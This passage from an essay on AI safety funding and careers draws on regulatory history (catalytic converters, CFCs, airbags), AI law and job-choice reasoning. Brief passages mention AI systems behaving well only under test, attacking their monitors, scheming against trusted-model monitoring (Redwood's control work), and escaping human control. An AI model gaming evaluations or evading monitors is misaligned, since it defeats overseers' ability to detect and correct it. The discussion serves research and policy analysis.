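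General Motors had also spent heavily on converters by then, perhaps $215 million by one observer's estimate. It defended them when Ford and Chrysler asked Congress for weaker limits. A developer that had invested in a costly safety method might defend a law in the same way.

Suppliers had less freedom to speak. Engelhard's officials said Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for publicly contradicting Chrysler about whether converters would work. Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Whoever was right, a foundation can pay for evidence from researchers who don't depend on the industry for income.

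### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes. It found several candidates but largely stopped work around 1980, when the substitutes looked expensive and further American regulation looked unlikely. It resumed work in 1986, as governments were negotiating a treaty.

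The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, so that those countries had to stop almost all CFC production by 1996. The substitutes already worked in the laboratory before the treaty, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, build factories and redesign refrigerators.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of halving CFC use at $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45 per kilogram, about 30% less. Part of the saving came from companies that found they didn't need a substitute, such as electronics firms that changed their soldering so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. In rich countries, manufacturers and their customers paid most of the cost. Those countries also set up a fund to cover poorer countries'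 extra costs.

DuPont's pause is good evidence about p0 without a mandate. The company knew about the danger and had candidate substitutes, but it stopped working on them when it no longer expected a rule. It is harder to say how much the early research helped once the treaty was coming. DuPont didn't have to start from nothing in 1986, but it might have found the same chemicals quickly without the earlier work.

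Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. This shows that a technique prepared for one danger can cause another.

### Airbags

Airbags were on sale long before any rule required them. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke et al., 2004) describes how General Motors offered them as an option from 1974 to 1976. The company had prepared to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags but sold slightly over 10,000. Dealers partly blamed the price of $225–315. John DeLorean, a former executive, thought the price would have been about $100 under the company's usual accounting.

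A 1984 rule required cars to protect people who didn't fasten a seatbelt themselves, starting with 10% of 1987 models and reaching all 1990 models. Carmakers could choose how to comply, and Elizabeth Dole, the transport secretary, doubted that they would simply take the cheapest option. She also gave extra credit for airbags. But many companies, especially Asian ones, fitted automatic seatbelts, which were cheaper but unpopular with drivers. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags, with the last deadlines in 1997 for cars and 1998 for light trucks.

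By then the change was well under way. The three big Detroit companies sold about 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990, partly because buyers were starting to care more about safety. The 1984 rule got carmakers to start installing airbags, competition drove much of the later adoption, and the 1991 law required every carmaker to complete the change.

Engineers who took airbag systems apart estimated what a driver's airbag from Ford cost buyers, in 2002 dollars:

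| Car | Production volume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo, late 1980s | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Tempo, late 1980s | 350,000 | $391 |
| Crown Victoria, 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Taurus, 2000 | 250,000 | about $180 |

Making more of the same airbag cut its cost by about two-thirds, and better technology then cut it by roughly half. A mandate can therefore make a safety technique cheaper by guaranteeing a large market. AI developers could spread the cost of research and testing in the same way, but a larger market wouldn't help with a method that needs 40% more computing for every answer. Reducing that computing would take better engineering, as it did for Anthropic's filter against weapons requests.

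Buyers paid most of the cost, but not always through an obvious price rise. Carmakers added more of the cost to popular or profitable models, spread it over several years, or made standard features optional. Abeles and colleagues found little or no effect on sales.

The airbags that hardly anyone bought in the 1970s later helped preserve the rule requiring automatic protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to abandon that rule, partly because regulators hadn't considered requiring airbags specifically. The 10,000 cars with airbags also gave researchers and insurers evidence about how airbags performed on the road.

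### Would the rule have produced the method anyway?

The main objection to preparing costly methods is that a strict rule prompts the research needed to meet it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply after the 1970 Act, then declined from the mid-1970s to fewer than 50 a year. They didn't recover until the late 1980s, shortly before Congress tightened the limits again in 1990.

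Lee and colleagues also compared patents with the estimated cost of complying with the rules, adjusting for the total number of car patents. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when the strictest new requirements arrived, but not in between. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded. These results support the objection and suggest that the 20% in the calculation could be much too low for an industry with capable engineers and a clear target.

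The study can't show how much the engineers depended on earlier work, though. Its patent data begin in 1970, after more than a decade of research on converters, and a patent count gives a small improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. The study also gives no reason to rely on industry before a rule is expected, since companies applied for few patents when the limits weren't changing.

Even if a mandate is certain to produce the method eventually, the delay may matter. American carmakers took about five years to fit converters widely after the 1970 Act, and in 1977 Congress postponed some of the original limits to 1980 and 1981. Suppose an AI mandate would also need five years to produce Method C, after which companies would use it as often as if it had been ready at the start. With the earlier 15% yearly chance that the dangerous period begins, the chance that it begins during those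 five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Having the method ready under a mandate would then be worth 50 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.56, or 3.9. If a ready method took two years to install, it would help only in the remaining three, and the figure would drop to 2.0. (Both figures assume that the danger hasn't begun when the mandate arrives.)

Car exhaust is also much easier to regulate than alignment. An inspector can run an engine on a standard test and measure pollution in grams per mile, so Congress could set a limit and let companies work out how to meet it. No comparable test measures how likely an AI system is to turn against its developer. If lawmakers can't specify the result, they may have to specify a method or a procedure, and they can hardly specify a method that nobody has invented. Early research on hidden faults is therefore more valuable than the history of catalytic converters suggests.

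Measuring results isn't foolproof even for cars. Johnson discusses Volkswagen, whose software fully turned on a car's nitrogen oxide controls only under official test conditions. An AI system that recognises tests could likewise behave well only during them, without anyone at the company intending it.

### Methods that don't fit, and crises that favour the familiar

A method developed for today's models may not work on those that exist when a law arrives. A reader of Shlegeris's Redwood Research post on safety budgets wanted a set of cheap control techniques that companies could readily adopt, but worried that AI systems would get good enough at hacking to attack the monitors. If Method C has only a 50% chance of fitting later systems, its value falls from 5.4 to 2.7.

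Converters had a milder version of this problem. In 1978 three-way converters worked only on four-cylinder cars, and carmakers adapted them to larger engines within about two years. Airbags had a worse version, killing some people in low-speed crashes, mostly small women, children and infants. A funder preparing a method for a mandate should therefore also pay for tests on new models and unusual users, and for repeating them as long as the mandate might still come. The calculation above doesn't include that expense.

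People in a crisis may also choose a method they already understand over the best one available. California's carmakers adjusted their engines in the 1960s, many companies chose automatic belts in the 1980s, and Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations in 2023. All three were easier than adopting a new technique, and two of them left much of the problem in place. A journal article describing Method C might do little to change such a choice. Mercedes did more to promote airbags by selling them on expensive cars from 1984, which gave other carmakers a working example to copy. For a costly AI method, the equivalent might be using it on a few high-risk systems whose owners can afford it.

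A mandate may not last, either. In the early 1970s American regulators accepted Ford's idea for a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened the seatbelt. When it appeared in 1974 models, many drivers disconnected it, and the House of Representatives soon voted by a large margin to end the requirement. Users might react similarly if an AI system suddenly became 40% slower or more expensive, especially if they had begun to forget the accident.

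### How weak rules can backfire

A mandate can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The developer does some safety work first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the final product.

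The simplest version of the model leaves out performance. Suppose revenue is four times the final level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 1, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The final level is 2, so each company receives 4 in revenue, spends 1, and makes a profit of 3.

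Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 1.6. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist has to reach 1.6 anyway. The specialist spends 2.56 (1.6²) and receives 3.2, half the revenue, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 3.2 and spends nothing on safety. This is better than its earlier profit of 3, so it stops safety work and the rule reduces safety from 2 to 1.6.

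A stricter rule avoids this. With a minimum of 2.2, the final product is safer than before, although the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Requiring the developer to supply a safety of at least 1 also works, even if the specialist's minimum stays at 1.6, because the final level then returns to 2. Laufer and colleagues found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can leave both better off than having no rule, since each can count on the other to do its share.

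The model assumes that customers pay for safety, so it fits visible faults much better than hidden ones. It also reduces safety to a single number that everyone can observe. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for Method C. If Method C has to be built into the training of the underlying model, a law that applies only to hospitals can't get it adopted, and might give that model's developer a reason to do less about safety.

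### What AI law requires now

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, test their models, take suitable precautions and report serious incidents.

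The code lists precautions such as filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse certain requests. It also lists techniques that offer strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is close to what researchers working on provably safe designs hope to provide. These are only examples, and the developer chooses which precautions suit its model.

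California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose their safety techniques. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

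A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 also focuses on testing. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a system.

So the European code, the California law and the Senate bill all require a process, but none of them requires a particular alignment technique. This is reasonable because methods change quickly, and a law that had required the best technique of 2022 might now be keeping developers on RLHF when they could be replacing it. But a developer can satisfy a process rule by carefully documenting cheap precautions.

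If the mandate in the calculation were a rule of this kind, 70% would be far too high. Suppose companies would use Method C 10% of the time under the mandate if it were ready and 5% if it weren't. Its value would be 50 × (0.028 − 0.01), or 0.9, well below Method B's. A funder preparing for a mandate may therefore need to pay for more than the method. Regulators would also need a test outsiders can run to check whether a company has installed the method, and evidence strong enough that a developer who hadn't installed it would have to explain why.

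## Choosing where to work

Suppose a researcher has two job offers, one from a frontier lab to make its models easier to monitor, and one from a nonprofit to study accidents between AI agents made by different companies. She can apply the same two tests to her time that a foundation can apply to its money, asking whether somebody else would do the work and whether anyone will use it.

### Crowded and nearly empty fields

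Neglectedness is one of three factors that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, use to compare problems. The other two are importance and tractability. One set of definitions lets them multiply:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in people working on it
- neglectedness = percentage increase in people working on it ÷ one extra person

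The middle terms cancel, leaving the good that one extra person does. An extra person enlarges a field of 10 people by 10% and a field of 100 by 1%. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, that person does ten times as much good in the smaller one.

This treats a 10% increase as equally useful in both fields, which assumes logarithmic returns, with progress proportional to ln N in a field of N people. Growing from 10 people to 20 then achieves as much as growing from 100 to 200, and one more person adds ln(1 + 1/N), which is 0.095 in a field of 10 and 0.010 in a field of 100. The assumption is plausible because the first people in a field can take the easiest and most promising questions. But a field may also be small because people tried it and made no progress, and its low tractability could then cancel the advantage of its small size.

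The formula also fails for very small fields. When N is zero, ln N is minus infinity, so the first person would be infinitely valuable. Cotra argued that, for most people, the value of joining a field rises at first as the field grows and falls later. A nearly empty field has nobody to mentor a newcomer, nobody for an experienced researcher to hire, and nobody to act on the results.

Progress has this shape under a slightly different formula, 50 × ln(1 + N²/100). In a small field, it grows with the square of N, roughly as it would if it came from pairs of colleagues helping each other. In a large field, it grows almost exactly like 100 × ln N. The table shows what one more person adds under each formula.

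| People already in the field | Logarithmic returns | Returns that rise first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With rising returns, joining the field of 10 is worth five times as much as joining the field of 100, and more than three times as much as joining the field of one. The best size of about 10 comes from the numbers in the invented formula, and nobody has measured the best size for alignment. Cotra thought in 2021 that practical alignment experiments were near the rising part of the curve, and warned that this could change quickly.

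### How many people work on AI safety

Published counts of AI safety staff vary widely. One estimate from September 2025 put about 620 people in technical safety work at 68 organisations, and about 490 more in governance, advocacy and related subjects. Only 85 of the technical staff were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute had 50, and most of the others worked at nonprofits, start-ups and university groups.

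Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. It gives her figure for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as roughly 373 people, or 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 estimate found 15, so the two figures can't cover the same jobs. Depending on which is right, the leading labs employ between a seventh and two-fifths of the people in these counts.

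Both shares are probably too high, because many academics study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Two of the largest machine-learning conferences accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or one of its funders.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to which lab to join. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people. If returns to headcount are logarithmic, one more person would achieve more than 50 times as much there as at OpenAI. But xAI's record with Grok suggests that a safety researcher would have trouble getting anything adopted, so the work might be much less tractable there.

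The field as a whole is no longer nearly empty, but it still lacks mentors. Training programmes expect to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Meanwhile, employers struggle to find senior people to supervise those they hire. A beginner should therefore give a lot of weight to who would supervise her. An experienced researcher may do more good by supervising several beginners than by running her own experiments.

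### Who would take the job otherwise

The three-factor framework treats a new researcher as an addition to the field, but if she turns down a job, the employer will often hire somebody else. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so by taking it she probably saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

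80,000 Hours had used this argument since its early days, sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact in a job was close to zero. By 2015 it thought that version was misleading, for three reasons. The employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. The best candidate may be much better than the second-best. And a second-best candidate who isn't hired can do something useful elsewhere.

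The last point could affect the researcher with two offers. Suppose she would do 10 units of good at the lab, where the second-best candidate would do 8, and 6 at the nonprofit, which has no other candidate. On the simple view, she adds only 2 units by joining the lab and 6 by joining the nonprofit, so she should choose the nonprofit. The table instead shows the total good that she and the second-best candidate would do.

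| The lab's second choice | She joins the lab | She joins the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise work on products | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Would otherwise do safety work worth 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Doesn't exist, so the job stays empty | 10 | 6 |

The simple view is right only in the first row. Even this table is incomplete, because the second choice may take a job from a third person, and so on. 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or giving more weight to things that are easier to judge, such as how well you fit the job and whether the organisation does valuable work.

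80,000 Hours also objected to people using replaceability to excuse harm. A researcher who thinks a lab is making a catastrophe more likely can't dismiss her contribution because the lab would otherwise hire someone else. Even if her joining adds only half the harm it seems to, that is still a large harm. Many moral theories also forbid harming people even when someone else would have done so. 80,000 Hours apologised for correcting its advice too slowly, and worried that it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours.

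Founders are harder to replace than employees. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab and used a grant to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had moved more slowly. If they had taken those offers, no second-best candidate would have started the organisation in their place.

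### What a lab can offer

Rohin Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work that makes AI systems safe. He has an interest in thinking so because he leads one of these teams. But employees are best placed to check that a safety measure doesn't harm the rest of the model, and they can study unreleased models and experiment with training.

Some jobs hardly exist outside AI companies. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he left to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. An outsider can publish suggestions about how Claude should behave, but Anthropic decides which to use.

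How much a particular person would add depends on what the lab lacks. Shah said his team increasingly needed people who would put an obvious measure into the product without insisting on the ideal one or writing a paper about it. That work involves more software engineering and somewhat less machine-learning research. A good engineer who enjoys it may therefore be harder to replace at Google DeepMind than a more original researcher who would soon get bored.

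Employees can also draw attention to a danger by quitting. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The heads of AI companies added to the attention by calling for a slowdown. A university researcher with the same fears would probably have drawn less notice. But a researcher can resign from a lab only once, and afterwards has no say in what it builds.

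### What is easier outside

The agent accidents in the nonprofit's offer fall under multi-agent safety, where Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. They also found none on controlling untrusted AI. That area has since become the best example of what outsiders can achieve. Shah told Wiblin that the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind was probably Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if the system is trying to cause it.

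Redwood distinguishes between trusted models, which are too weak to be much of a threat, and untrusted ones, which are more capable and might be scheming. A company could have a trusted model check an untrusted model's work and send suspicious cases to a person. Redwood showed how to test several such arrangements and compare their safety and usefulness. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Shah said Redwood's work greatly influenced how he thought about monitoring. In the medium term, he expects the company to rely on arguments like Redwood's to claim that Gemini is safe to use internally.

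Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, only 9 were about control, compared with 657 on interpretability. Redwood publishes much of its work elsewhere, so the true gap is smaller. A researcher who chooses a neglected subject can't count on the success Redwood had, because Redwood's work happened to suit something Google DeepMind already wanted to do. Work on agent accidents, for example, might go unused until a company wants it.

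Outsiders can also investigate and criticise companies more freely. Redwood investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face incident, and readers would have had more reason to doubt a report from OpenAI's own staff. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a public statement. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. An Anthropic employee who agreed with the statement would have risked a great deal by signing it.

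Universities also have an advantage in publication, because their researchers need to publish to have a career, while a lab may keep a useful result from its competitors. A government institute can offer some of the benefits of both. For example, AISI tested several of Anthropic's models and also published its doubts about what the tests could show. But its access depends on the companies' cooperation unless a law requires them to provide it.

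### What has changed by 2026

AI systems now do a growing share of safety research, so computing matters more and the number of researchers matters less. Suppose a field has 10 people, and each can afford to run AI agents that do the work of nine more, giving the field an effective size of 100. A newcomer with the same computing budget still enlarges the field by 10%, while one with no budget enlarges it by only 1%. The nonprofit's offer could therefore be worth ten times as much with a generous computing budget as without one.

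Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up capability research, as long as companies are willing to devote computing power to it. Safety staff inside a lab therefore have something important to argue for. He was much less confident that AI would speed up governance, partly because people in governance may not want to use it. Speeding up governance was one of the two things he would consider if he had to change career, which is a reason for some technical researchers to consider a government institute.

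Outsiders have better access to strong models than they used to, but it remains uneven. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, examine and retrain. This would be enough for many experiments on training and hidden faults, but it wouldn't let anyone study how a leading lab's unreleased model developed during training. Apollo Research did something like that with o3 by working with OpenAI.

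Money has changed the most. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. By 2025, Coefficient Giving alone was giving more than 40 times as much. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Associated Press, published by KQED, 22 November 2026).

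Earlier in 2026, each founder held an estimated 1.8% of the company. If that is still true, the pledges are worth 7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1.5 trillion, or about $150 billion. The founders may give it over decades and to many causes besides AI safety, and the estimate will change with the share price.

A researcher who was thinking of taking a lab's higher salary and donating much of it now has less reason to. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that a large donor was harder to replace than most employees, because so few people give away 30% of their income. That is still true of most causes. In AI safety, one employee's donations will add little to the founders' pledges unless she supports work that the main funders won't. Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures, its largest donor, has declined some outstanding opportunities.

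The field is increasingly short of people who can decide where the money should go. Perhaps 30–60 people in the world assess AI safety grants full-time. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when it hires one fewer, the money usually waits another year. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but the claim is plausible given how fast budgets have grown. For a researcher with good judgement about other people's projects, grantmaking may be more valuable than either of her two offers.

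Funding could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier labs' valuations or revenue are to fall by about 80% within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude. Chen suspects that older donors have also invested heavily in AI, so most of the field's funders could lose money at the same time. Another comment was that such a crash might be fine, because safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled. It would still be a problem for someone who had just left a secure job for a nonprofit with one year's funding.

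### Whether outsiders stay independent

Working outside a lab doesn't guarantee independence, because outside groups also need money, computing power and an audience. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. The foundation had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Each of those decisions may have been right, but when one donor provides so much of the money, researchers have a strong reason to propose whatever that donor likes.

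Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to honour people who took risks on ambitious safety projects, including projects that failed. Shlegeris replied that he needed to know which projects Braun meant. He was glad that some people had tried ambitious theoretical work, but he thought that attempts to reverse-engineer AI models had probably been bad for the field overall, because they occupied people who could have done something better. He also thought that the ambition had made this research worse. So a funder who steers researchers towards modest, useful projects may sometimes be helping them.

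Labs also influence what outside researchers work on. The Thinking Machines announcement lists research directions that the company finds promising, such as making models better at defending computer systems without making them much better at attacking them. The company also invites other proposals, but an applicant who needs the credits has a reason to choose from the list.

The new philanthropic money could make this worse. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood, which investigated OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Some critics expect donors from Anthropic to favour technical research that suits AI companies over campaigns to restrain them. This could shift the field without anyone threatening a nonprofit, because if donors slightly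 prefer one kind of work, the groups that do it will grow faster and hire more people.

Outsiders still have more ways to resist pressure than employees. A nonprofit that loses one funder can look for another, and it doesn't need a company's permission to publish. The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic just as the company's founders were about to become some of the largest potential donors in its field. That is only one case, and groups that decided not to criticise a company wouldn't have announced their decision.

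Before accepting the nonprofit's offer, the researcher could ask who funds it, how long the money will last, and what it has published that a funder or a frontier lab disliked. She should ask the lab which of its safety team's proposals would make a product slower or less popular, and whether it adopted any of them.
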